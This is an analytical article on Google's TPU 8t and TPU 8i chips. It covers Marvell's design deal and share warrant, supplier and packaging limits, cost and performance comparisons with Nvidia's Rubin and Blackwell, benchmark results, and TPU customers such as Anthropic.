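| Type of chip in Marvell's filing | What it does | Closest earlier report |
|---|---|---|
| AI inference accelerator | Runs finished models | The new inference TPU |
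| Near-memory compute | Does arithmetic right beside the memory | The memory processing unit |
| Memory interface controller | Connects processors to additional memory | Possibly the memory processing unit |
| Network interface controller | Moves data between a server and the network | The networking chip for "TPUv8e" |
| Storage controller | Manages drives | None |

The match does not prove that the two chips from April are going ahead. On the August call, chief executive Matt Murphy said the arrangement covers programs already under way, new orders and "future potential programs", but he did not say which group any of the five types belongs to. An inference accelerator that attaches to the TPU ecosystem also might not be a TPU. CBINEWS' *拿下Google芯片设计大单后，Marvell股价大涨9.8%* (2026) suggests that Marvell could work on successors to TPU 8i, but this is speculation.

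### What Google has committed to

With the contract, Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy about 59 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each until August 2033. Google would pay $12.2 billion for all of them. A small part of the shares becomes available over the first year. The rest become available in 240 installments, one for every $500 million that Google and its affiliates spend on the custom chips through Marvell's fiscal year 2033.

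240 × $500 million = $120 billion

Google would have to spend that much to get every share, but the figure is not an order, and Marvell describes the purchases as "discretionary". On the August call, a J.P. Morgan analyst calculated that the sum averages about $18.5 billion a year over the term. Marvell expected total revenue of only $12 billion for its current fiscal year.

The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on Marvell's share price. Each installment covers about 240,000 shares. At $237, the closing price on the day of the announcement, Google could make $7.3 million on an installment, or 1.5% of the $500 million it had spent. The gain would be almost 10% if the share price rose to twice the $206.58 exercise price, and zero if it fell below the exercise price.

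Murphy said the Google programs would have a large effect on Marvell's revenue only in fiscal 2029, roughly calendar 2028, and later, and that the company's existing forecasts through fiscal 2028 already included them. This timing fits a memory unit whose design Google and Marvell finish in 2027. Investors had hoped for more revenue sooner. Marvell's shares had risen 9.8% when it announced the deal, but they fell 8% in early trading on August 28, according to Reuters' *Marvell shares slide as concerns over timing of Google AI deal revenue* (2026). On December 1, Marvell reported quarterly revenue of $3.16 billion and forecast about $3.9 billion for the next quarter. Reuters' *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* (2026) attributes this to demand for custom chips and optical networking and gives no separate figure for Google.

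### What a memory processing unit would do

The Decoder describes the unit as splitting work with the TPU according to how much computing and how much memory each task needs. In decoding, the obvious task to hand over is attention, in which the chip reads a user's whole KV cache but does little arithmetic with it. Google hasn't published a design, but the work could be divided like this in each layer:

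1. The TPU computes the new token's query, key and value and sends them to the memory unit.
2. The memory unit adds the key and value to the user's cache, which it keeps in its own memory.
3. It compares the query with all the stored keys and forms the weighted average of the values.
4. It returns only that average, and the TPU continues with the experts.

This greatly reduces traffic between the chips. In the illustrative model from the section on TPU 8i, one layer's cache for a user with 8,000 tokens takes up 16 MB. If the query and the result each consist of 8,192 two-byte numbers, only about 35 KB would travel between the chips. With a million tokens, the layer's cache grows to 2 GB, but the traffic stays at about 35 KB.

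The time this saves depends on the load. With 10,000 users on 64 TPU 8i chips, reading the caches takes about 18 of the 20 milliseconds per token, so memory units with plenty of bandwidth could make the service several times faster. With 100 users and short conversations, reading the caches takes only 0.2 of 2.7 milliseconds. Each token would also need 60 round trips, one per layer. At 2 microseconds each, they would add 0.12 milliseconds and cancel most of that small gain. The TPU would also sit idle during each exchange unless it worked on a second group of users.

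Near-memory compute is one of the ideas Ma and Patterson proposed in January that Google left out of TPU 8i. A memory interface controller, a more modest step, would let a server attach ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper than HBM, for data the TPU doesn't need at once. If an agent waits ten seconds for a search result, its 1 GB cache could move out of HBM and return in about 16 milliseconds over a 64 GB/s link. Murphy said several large cloud companies are deploying Marvell's memory expansion chips, partly because memory is scarce.

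### Why Google might want another inference chip

By the earlier estimate, ordinary decoding uses only about 15% of TPU 8i's peak arithmetic. A chip built only for decoding could produce tokens just as fast with the same memory and a quarter of the multipliers, leaving less silicon to pay for. But it would have less spare arithmetic capacity for speculative decoding.

Nvidia has already taken this approach with an inference chip it released in March, using technology it had licensed from Groq for $20 billion. The Information mentioned that chip alongside the Marvell talks. Marvell has experience with this kind of chip because it designed Groq's first one, according to The Decoder. Google also has another option, a reported inference chip of its own called Frozen v2, which Futurum mentions.

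### Is it worth having several suppliers?

heise online's *Marvell* traces the talks to Google's wish to depend less on Broadcom as demand for TPUs rises sharply. With MediaTek and Marvell available, Google can ask for competing offers, and Broadcom has to price its next design accordingly. William Kerwin, a Morningstar analyst whom 郑 quotes, sees the Marvell deal mainly as a way for Google to support its growth, not to replace Broadcom. Broadcom's long-term agreement points the same way. 郑 also mentions a rumor that Google will bring AMD into the design of its tenth-generation TPU.

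Each partner works on a different chip, so Google can't switch suppliers if one falls behind. If MediaTek were late with TPU 8i, Broadcom couldn't deliver it instead, because a new physical design would take far too long. Google therefore gains bargaining power over the next generation but little protection against delays in the current one. Dividing the work this way limits duplicate engineering, but Google still has to explain its architecture to several teams and test different partners' link circuits with the same cables and optical switches.

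A delay could easily cost Google more than it saves by bringing in a competing supplier. Suppose Google spends $12 billion a year on an inference chip and a new partner charges 10% less, saving $1.2 billion a year. If the chip is three months late, Google has to replace $3 billion worth of inference capacity. Google says TPU 8i does up to 80% more inference per dollar than Ironwood, so the same capacity in Ironwood chips would cost up to $5.4 billion. That is up to $2.4 billion more, equal to two years of savings. A new partner is therefore a safer choice for a companion chip than for a TPU that the whole service depends on, which may be one reason Marvell's contract covers chips that attach to TPUs.

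Google's suppliers also work with its rivals. Broadcom designs chips for Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell at the end of March, and Marvell is developing switches for Nvidia's chip-to-chip links.

### Packaging and memory as the real limits

If Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell all rely on TSMC for wafers and packaging, adding design partners doesn't add factories. The partners would compete for the same capacity, though each may bring some it has already reserved. An order at Intel would add a second manufacturer, so Saleem's report, if true, would matter more than the small networking chip involved suggests.

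Packaging is scarce partly because AI packages are so large. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for 21 bases measuring 50 by 50 millimeters, so a million of them take about 48,000 wafers. At 60 by 50 millimeters, only 16 bases fit on a wafer, and a million take 62,500 wafers. Google hasn't published its package sizes, but TPU 8i is the larger chip and presumably uses more of this capacity than TPU 8t does.

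Assembly also wastes good parts, because one failure can mean throwing away a whole package, including its expensive memory. TPU 8t combines eight pieces of silicon (two dies and six HBM stacks) and TPU 8i at least eleven. If each piece has a 99% chance of surviving assembly and working, about 92% of TPU 8t packages and 90% of TPU 8i packages would work.

The TrendForce analyst expects Broadcom's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise from 13% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, and Google's shipments of its own AI chips to grow by 70% to 80%. Broadcom's share would grow by 69%, and TSMC has also been expanding total capacity, so Broadcom's allocation could support the growth in Google's shipments even though some of it goes to other customers. Google and Broadcom seem to have raised the limit that packaging puts on production so far, leaving other buyers a smaller share of capacity.

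HBM may be harder to secure. A million TPU 8t chips and a million TPU 8i chips would need 14 million HBM stacks, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them in large volumes. Google uses HBM3e, so it doesn't compete directly for the newer HBM4, but the memory makers produce both from the same limited supply of wafers. Google's design partners can't solve this problem, but they can reserve capacity by paying suppliers in advance. Marvell expects to pay about $1 billion this way this fiscal year.

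## How TPU 8 compares with Nvidia's chips on performance and cost

According to their specifications, Nvidia's Rubin GPU is about three times as fast as either eighth-generation TPU. A TPU can still produce cheaper output if it costs less than a third as much to own and run. Nobody outside Google has published a measurement of TPU 8t or TPU 8i, so the comparison relies on specifications, Google's claims and tests of Ironwood.

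### Chip by chip

| | Rubin GPU | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, FP4 | 35 PFLOPS | 12.6 PFLOPS | 10.1 PFLOPS |
| Peak arithmetic, FP8 | 17.5 PFLOPS | about 6.3 PFLOPS (estimate) | 5 to 10 PFLOPS (unclear) |
| Peak arithmetic, BF16 | 4 PFLOPS | about 3.15 PFLOPS (estimate) | Not published |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB (HBM4) | 216 GB (HBM3e) | 288 GB (HBM3e) |
| HBM bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
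| Direct links to other chips | 3 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per PFLOPS in FP4 | 86 GB/s | 190 GB/s | 238 GB/s |

The Rubin figures are those Nvidia lists for its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Nvidia also advertises 50 PFLOPS per GPU for inference, but marks that figure as sparse. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that Rubin can drop two of every four intermediate values while a model runs and skip the arithmetic for them. Nvidia has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy. The 35 PFLOPS that Nvidia lists for training counts all the arithmetic, as Google's figures do, so it is the right figure for comparing inference too. By that measure, Rubin has 2.8 times the peak speed of TPU 8t and 3.5 times that of TPU 8i.

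Many comparisons still use an older figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB/s in January, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives the same figure, along with 3.6 TB/s for the links. Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s for memory and 3 TB/s for the links without explaining the change, though its engineers still wrote 3.6 TB/s in a November post. The lower memory figure gives Rubin 2.2 times the bandwidth of TPU 8i, rather than 2.6 times.

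Rubin's lead also depends heavily on the number format. Going from BF16 to FP4 makes Rubin almost nine times as fast but TPU 8t only about four times as fast. If the BF16 estimate for TPU 8t is right, Rubin is only about 1.3 times as fast as TPU 8t in BF16. A team that can't use low precision for much of its training would gain far less from Rubin than the headline figures suggest.

Rubin, like Google's chips, leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused during decoding. It can perform about 1,820 operations for each byte it reads from HBM, close to TPU 8t's 1,930, while ordinary decoding needs fewer than 200. Its advantage in decoding comes from its faster HBM4 memory. Rubin can also store each weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of values. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would shrink the weights of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 GB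 to 1,090 GB. When a chip serves few users and spends most of its time reading weights, this would make decoding about a third faster, provided the model stays accurate.

AMD's MI455X is faster still on paper, with 40 PFLOPS in FP4 and 432 GB of HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware, but Google didn't try to build the fastest chip.

### How many chips connect directly

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | TPU 8i pod | TPU 8t superpod |
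|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 1,152 | 9,600 |
| Peak arithmetic, FP4 | 2.5 EFLOPS | 11.6 EFLOPS | 121 EFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | 20.7 TB | 332 TB | 2,074 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.4 PB/s | 9.9 PB/s | 63 PB/s |

A superpod has 133 times as many chips as an NVL72 rack but only 48 times the peak arithmetic performance. Matching that performance would take 48 racks, or 3,456 Rubin GPUs.

The Blackwell and Rubin racks that Nvidia sells each connect 72 GPUs through NVLink, its direct connection between GPUs. Tom's Hardware wrote in April that Nvidia could connect up to 576 accelerators in a single NVLink deployment, and Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* says that NVLink's fifth generation "scales to 576 GPUs", but this figure describes what the technology allows. When Nvidia tested 288 GPUs in September, it used four separate racks. Nvidia also sells Rubin racks in blocks of eight, which contain 576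 GPUs in total, but each rack is its own NVLink group.

The size of the group matters because links are slower outside it. A Rubin GPU can send about 12,000 gigabits a second to others in its rack and about 1,800 to the network outside, if both published figures count both directions. TPU 8t sends 9,600 gigabits a second inside the superpod and, by the earlier estimate, about 350 outside. The TPU's bandwidth falls much more steeply, but only when data leaves a group of 9,600 chips, compared with 72 for Rubin.

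The small group seems to be a manageable handicap for training. In November, Nvidia (2026) reported training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 256 and then on 1,024 Rubin GPUs. The larger system was almost four times as fast, which is 97% of perfect scaling, although its GPUs were spread over more than a dozen racks. According to Tom's Hardware, Google has an advantage in throughput at very large scale. That may be true for models too large to split efficiently within a rack, but Google has published no comparable scaling result for TPU 8t.

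For inference, one NVL72 rack can easily hold the largest open models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 7% of its memory. Spreading the weights over more chips shortens the time it takes to read them. With enough users to keep every expert busy, reading the weights takes about 1.1 milliseconds per token on one rack and about 0.17 on 1,024 TPU 8i chips. Saving about a millisecond is valuable at 300 tokens a second, when each token has only 3.3 milliseconds, but not at 50 tokens a second, when each has 20.

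The number of hops alone doesn't determine whether Boardfly or a Rubin rack responds faster, because even a single hop through one of Nvidia's switches can be slow. SemiAnalysis says its forthcoming network tests show that in many cases a TPU torus delivers small messages between experts faster than Nvidia's switches. Ibarra and colleagues report that the delay on Blackwell's links is several times that of TPUs, and that Rubin shortens it by needing fewer back-and-forth messages.

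### How a slower chip can be cheaper

The cost of output depends on two numbers:

cost per million tokens = cost per chip-hour ÷ millions of tokens per chip-hour

A chip with 45% of another's speed is cheaper per unit of work if it costs less than 45% as much per hour. Ibarra and colleagues estimate Rubin's total cost of ownership at $3.57 per GPU-hour, which includes the hardware, the data center and the electricity, but not a cloud company's profit. The table shows the hourly cost at which a TPU's output would cost the same as Rubin's, if both chips reach the same share of their peak speed.

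| Work | TPU speed relative to Rubin | TPU is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding on TPU 8i, limited by memory bandwidth | 45% | $1.60 per hour |
| Training on TPU 8t in FP4 | 36% | $1.29 per hour |
| Training on TPU 8t in BF16 | about 79% | about $2.81 per hour |

SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood costs Google $1.03 per chip-hour, and its published percentages imply about $1.21 for an outside company that buys the chips. TPU 8i could therefore cost an outside buyer about 32% more than Ironwood and still decode as cheaply as Rubin. To train as cheaply as Rubin, TPU 8t could cost only 6% more than Ironwood if TPU 8t and Rubin both trained entirely in FP4, but more than twice as much as Ironwood if both used BF16.

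Google can keep the hourly cost down because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its own chips, it uses the older HBM3e, and its pods don't need a large switch for every group of chips. Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that using MediaTek as well as Broadcom could reduce the cost per chip by up to 30%. XPU.pub expects TPU 8 to cost Google less to deploy and operate than Rubin, but points out that TPU 8's performance in practice also has to be similar.

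Power use can change the result where electricity is scarce. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the site's equipment, or 14 PFLOPS per kilowatt in FP4. TPU 8t would reach about 15 at the 820 watts estimated earlier, but that estimate leaves out hosts, networks and cooling, so Rubin is probably ahead. In BF16, TPU 8t would probably lead, with 3.8 PFLOPS per kilowatt before those overheads, compared with 1.6 for Rubin with them included.

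### Google's claims against Ironwood

Google compares its new chips with Ironwood, not with Nvidia's. Gupta and Mugazambi make three claims, all with "up to":

| Claim | Workload disclosed | Number format | Price or power basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t: 2.7 times the performance per dollar | "Large-scale training" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| TPU 8i: 80% more performance per dollar | Large mixture-of-experts models, particularly at low latency | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
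| Both chips: twice the performance per watt | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

"Per dollar" could refer to Google's own costs, the list price of renting a chip, or a price for large customers. Each would give a different result, and only Google can check a result based on its own costs.

The 2.7 in the training claim is close to the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds. Google (2025) rated Ironwood at 4,614 trillion operations a second in FP8, and TPU 8t's 12.6 PFLOPS in FP4 is 2.73 times that. If Google derived the 2.7 from this ratio, it assumed that an hour on each chip costs the same and that TPU 8t does all its arithmetic in FP4. In FP8, TPU 8t is only about 1.37 times as fast, so an hour on it would have to cost about half as much as an hour on Ironwood for the claim to be true. The match could also be a coincidence, because TPU 8t could achieve a measured gain of 2.7 by spending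 less time waiting for data.

The claimed inference gain can't come from memory speed alone, because TPU 8i reads its HBM only 17% faster than Ironwood. A large reduction in waiting between chips could explain it. This example uses the illustrative model from the section on TPU 8i, again on 64 chips with 8,000 tokens of context per user, and assumes 1.8 milliseconds of waiting per token on Ironwood. With 100 users and equal cost per chip-hour, TPU 8i would be 80% better if Boardfly and the Collectives Acceleration Engine cut the waiting by 62%. The table applies the same cut to larger numbers of users.

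| Users at once | Time per token, Ironwood | Time per token, TPU 8i | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 ms | 1.6 ms | 80% |
| 4,000 | 10.9 ms | 8.5 ms | 28% |
| 10,000 | 23.4 ms | 19.3 ms | 21% |

A cut of 62% is ambitious but possible, given Google's claims for the two features. If Google stored the weights in FP4 on TPU 8i and in FP8 on Ironwood, a cut of 42% would be enough. Either way, Google qualifies its claim with "particularly at low-latency targets", so an operator that serves thousands of users at moderate speed should expect a gain closer to 25% than to 80%.

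The claim about power is the hardest to assess, because the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could account for much of the gain.

### What SemiAnalysis measured on Ironwood

The best outside evidence on cost is for the previous TPU, Ironwood. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis compared it with two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 (Blackwell) and the B300 (Blackwell Ultra). All three ran Qwen3.5 in FP8, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. The test did not use speculative decoding, and it ran prefill and decoding on the same chips.

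The hourly costs below and the speeds at 100 tokens a second are derived from SemiAnalysis' published costs and percentages. Costs per million tokens are for input and output tokens combined.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| **At 100 tokens a second per user** | | | |
| Tokens per second per chip | about 1,860 | about 2,170 | about 2,270 |
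| Cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| **At 20 tokens a second per user** | | | |
| Tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Average wait for the first token | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |

At 100 tokens a second, Ironwood was about 14% slower than the B200, but its output cost 19% less. At 20 tokens a second, it was slightly faster than both GPUs and had its largest cost advantage, but users waited more than twice as long for the first token as on the B300. A service that has to start answering within three seconds couldn't use that setting on Ironwood.

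Ironwood's cost advantage narrows when the comparison is based on the time taken to complete the whole response. With a typical response time of 20 seconds, a million tokens cost $0.098 on Ironwood, $0.106 on the B200 and $0.132 on the B300. At around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper than Ironwood.

The ranking also depends on SemiAnalysis's cost estimates. At 100 tokens a second, the B200 would tie with Ironwood if it cost $1.41 an hour instead of $1.73.

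Google's engineers helped prepare the test, and the work took hundreds of hours. Some of it was specific to this model and benchmark. One set of changes raised throughput by 13% with four simultaneous requests. Nvidia also tunes its software for benchmarks, so the tuning isn't unfair. But a customer with an unusual model shouldn't expect the same result without similar effort.

Google also started with Qwen3.5, a favorable example because it suits Google's hardware. By contrast, the attention in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss works with lists of only 64 numbers, so it can use at most a quarter of Ironwood's 256-wide systolic array. Nvidia's matrix units work on smaller blocks and lose very little on such a model. SemiAnalysis considers it rational for Google to begin with models that fit well.

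Nvidia did better when SemiAnalysis's comparison included the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, using disaggregated serving, which runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips. The GB300 then delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood in the middle range of response times, while Ironwood remained competitive at the fast and slow ends. The software for outside TPU customers couldn't yet separate the two stages efficiently. The comparison used Google's internal cost of $1.03. At the $1.21 implied for outside buyers, Nvidia's lead in the middle range would be about 50%.

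By November, Google's software had largely closed that gap. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, published results for four models on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that imitates agents with long contexts and many rounds of interaction:

- On Qwen3.5, with prefill and decoding now separate on the TPUs too, Ironwood beat the GB300 in FP8 at every speed and roughly matched it when the GB300 used FP4.
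- On GLM-5.2 in FP8, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's GPUs were still cheaper in FP4, with some loss of accuracy.
- On Kimi K3, Ironwood was competitive with the GB300 rack and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as older or smaller systems.
- On Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed for GPUs, Ironwood was competitive.

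Outside software companies submitted the Kimi K3 and Muse Spark results, so the September result is less likely to have depended on one well-chosen model. Nvidia responded with a new FP4 submission for the GB300, but Shan and colleagues found that it was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood in FP8 for outside customers over most of the range. They expect Nvidia could regain a slight lead in FP4 with more work.

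These results show that Google can compete with Blackwell on cost with a chip that lacks fast 4-bit arithmetic. They don't show how TPU 8i compares with Rubin. SemiAnalysis plans to test TPU 8i in FP4 and strongly believes it will be competitive with the Rubin rack.

### How much cheaper Rubin is than Blackwell

TPU 8i has to compete with a better Nvidia system than Ironwood did. In July, Ibarra and colleagues analyzed early results for Rubin from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on an engineering sample of the NVL72 rack, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. SemiAnalysis had not verified the data.

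The article opens with the claim that Rubin delivers 5 times the performance per dollar of the GB200 NVL72, the first Blackwell rack, but its detailed results are less dramatic. With GB200 software from July 2026, output on Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper at up to 100 tokens a second per user and 3 times cheaper at 200 to 250. The factor of 5 appears in two comparisons. One is at 200 tokens a second, against a GB200 running software from 2025. The other is at 300 tokens a second, a speed the GB200 can't reach, so Rubin is compared with a GB300 at the limit of its range.

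Rubin's greatest strength is therefore speed. It could serve users at 350 tokens a second, which neither Blackwell rack could do, at a cost of $4.18 per million output tokens. That cost isn't comparable with Ironwood's $0.181, because the model is different and the Ironwood figure also includes input tokens, which are much cheaper.

At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.222 on the B200. If Rubin cuts that cost by a factor of 1.5, they would cost about $0.15. If TPU 8i is 28% better than Ironwood, as in the example with 4,000 users, they would cost about $0.14 on TPU 8i. This rough projection mixes different models, number formats and ways of serving, so the difference between the two figures is not meaningful. But it suggests that Google needs most of its claimed 80% improvement just to keep the position Ironwood holds against Blackwell. At 200 tokens a second, where Rubin costs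 a third as much per token as its predecessor, even the full 80% might not be enough.

### The MLPerf rounds of 2026

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and its inference tests measure how fast a system runs a trained model. Companies choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use, which makes the results hard to compare, as The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* explains. The results also leave out price.

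| Round | Published | Nvidia | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference v6.0 | April | Results for every model | No Ironwood result |
| Training v6.0 | June | Fastest on every test, with Blackwell | No TPU 8 result announced |
| Inference v6.1 | September | First Rubin results, up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 | No TPU 8 result announced |
| Training v6.1 | November | First Rubin training results | 10 results, on Ironwood and Nvidia GPUs |

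Before 2026, Google last entered a TPU in the MLPerf inference tests in April 2025, with Trillium, and it entered none in the next round, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. XPU.pub wrote in April 2026 that MLPerf data for TPU 8 would show how competitive the chips are.

In November, Google (2026) published results for Ironwood and for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which it also rents out. Schilling (2026) wrote in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google was keeping pace with Nvidia. But some of Google's ten results came from Nvidia hardware, so not all of them are evidence for the TPU.

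Rubin was the fastest system on six of the seven training tests, and a much larger cluster of GB300 GPUs won the other. With the same number of GPUs, Rubin was twice as fast as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, taking 4.1 minutes on 1,024 GPUs instead of 8.0, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests. Nvidia rates Rubin's peak FP4 training speed at 3.5 times that of the original Blackwell. But the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the original in June, so a Rubin that is 1.5 times as fast as the GB300 would be at most 2.4 times as fast as the original. If TPU 8t loses a similar share of its peak gain, that gain would fall from 2.7 times to less than 2 times.

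Nvidia's largest claim comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a new MLCommons test for agents. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Rubin delivers more than 10 times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3. The Rubin result is provisional, and the GB300 result looks very weak. The GB300 system handled 48 requests at a time on 48 GPUs and produced 2,210 tokens a second, while the Rubin system handled 1,024 requests on 32 GPUs and produced 41,414. That is a 28-fold gain per GPU between two generations, far larger than any improvement in the hardware specifications, so much of it probably comes from poorly tuned software on the GB300. Shan and colleagues found Ironwood competitive with the GB300 on Kimi K3 in their own benchmark, but combining that result with Nvidia's tenfold figure would greatly exaggerate Rubin's lead over Ironwood.

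## Who buys TPUs, and what that means for Nvidia

Companies outside Google used to have to rent TPUs through Google Cloud. With Ironwood, Google began selling them outright as well, according to SemiAnalysis. In November 2026, Vahdat described TPUs in customers' own data centers as the newest part of the business.

The eighth generation isn't on general sale yet, though a few large customers may get the chips early. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed all four systems as "Coming soon", and there was no sign of a launch by early December. Ironwood was the newest TPU listed as generally available.

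### Renting, buying and leasing

| | Who owns the chips | Where they run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | Google | Google's data centers | About 600,000 TPUs for Anthropic |
| Purchase | The customer | The customer's or a partner's data centers | About 400,000 TPUs for Anthropic |
| Lease | Broadcom or a group of investors | Data centers that partners run for the customer | Anthropic's five-year lease |

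Renting suits companies whose needs change, because Google bears the risk that a chip will sit idle or become outdated. An owner pays for every hour of the chip's life, whether or not the chip is in use. For Ironwood, the earlier estimate puts that at about $1.21 an hour. If Google Cloud charged a hypothetical $2 an hour, owning would be cheaper only for a company that kept its chips busy more than 60% of the time. An owner also has to run a machine that Google designed for its own data centers, with liquid cooling and optical switches.

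Google's selling prices are secret. Anthropic published many of its contracts when it filed to go public in October 2026, but it blacked out the prices per pod, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Leasing is the newest of the three, and the filing describes it in the most detail. Under Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The equipment is TPUs, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

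Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion of that rent, about a third, without handing over any cash. When a quarterly payment falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so Anthropic would owe $1.56 billion on a $1 billion note after five years. If Anthropic issues a note while in breach of the agreement, the rate is 13% and the debt would reach $1.90 billion. The notes can be converted into Anthropic shares.

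In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* summarized press reports of a similar arrangement. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centers in four states. Broadcom would protect the lenders holding the safest debt against a fall in the chips' resale value. That protection matters because far fewer companies could use a secondhand TPU than a secondhand Nvidia GPU. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed.

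### Anthropic's orders

Anthropic is the largest outside customer, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. Its agreements have grown quickly:

| Published | What Anthropic gets | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TPUs through Google Cloud | Up to 1 million chips, well over 1 GW | Capacity from 2026 |
| April 2026 | Next-generation TPUs through Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | From 2027 |
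| November 2026 | Hosting by Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| November 2026 | More TPU computing | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Leased TPUs | $125.2 billion | Five years |

The rows overlap because the dollar amounts partly pay for the capacity in the first two rows. Google Cloud (2025) announced access to "up to" a million chips, which is weaker than the commitment to more than a million that SemiAnalysis describes.

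In April, Anthropic (2026) said only "multiple gigawatts". The 3.5 GW figure comes from Broadcom's securities filing, and is in addition to the 1 GW arriving in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Neither company said how many chips this would involve. If a million Ironwood chips need roughly a gigawatt, each takes about 1 kilowatt, including its share of hosts, networks and cooling. By the earlier estimates, TPU 8t draws about 37% more than Ironwood, so 3.5 GW would power about 2.6 million TPU 8t chips.

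Under the hosting contract, Anthropic owes Google the $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, had already reported in September that Anthropic must make up the difference if it spends less. Spread evenly, the minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. In April, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider.

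Some of Anthropic's commitments are less firm. The amended filing lists $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. About a quarter of that, $213.8 billion, is subject to cancellation rights or unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*.

Anthropic looks able to pay the $69.8 billion it owes in the 12 months from the end of September. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, and it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit even before its stock market listing in November. Its ability to pay in later years depends on revenue continuing to grow, and its bill for computing and infrastructure rose by 77% in a quarter when revenue rose by 47%.

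Anthropic is still using Nvidia GPUs despite these orders. It has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia GPU computing from SpaceX through 2029. That averages up to about $33 billion a year, twice the minimum it owes Google. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing will peak in 2027 and that chips built by Broadcom will make up more than 70% by the end of the decade. Most of the effect on Nvidia would therefore come after 2027, and Anthropic could change its plans before then.

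### Other customers

Meta is probably the most important of the other TPU customers. According to The Information, it agreed in February 2026 to rent TPUs from Google Cloud for several years in a deal worth billions of dollars. Meta is one of Nvidia's largest customers and also designs its own chips with Broadcom, so it has other options if Google's terms are poor.

Google Cloud says its customer Citadel Securities, a trading firm, runs research workloads on Ironwood two to four times faster and at 30% lower cost. It also says work that used to take days or weeks now takes hours or even minutes. A fourfold speedup doesn't fully explain this, because a job that used to take a week would still take 42 hours. Perhaps Citadel Securities also spreads its largest jobs over more chips than before. Google doesn't say what hardware the firm used previously, so the example is of little use for comparing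 Ironwood with Nvidia's current GPUs.

Two smaller customers report similar gains. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, trains models twice as fast at no extra cost. Lightricks completes 40% more training steps a day on a video model with 13 billion parameters, but it had to move its code to JAX first.

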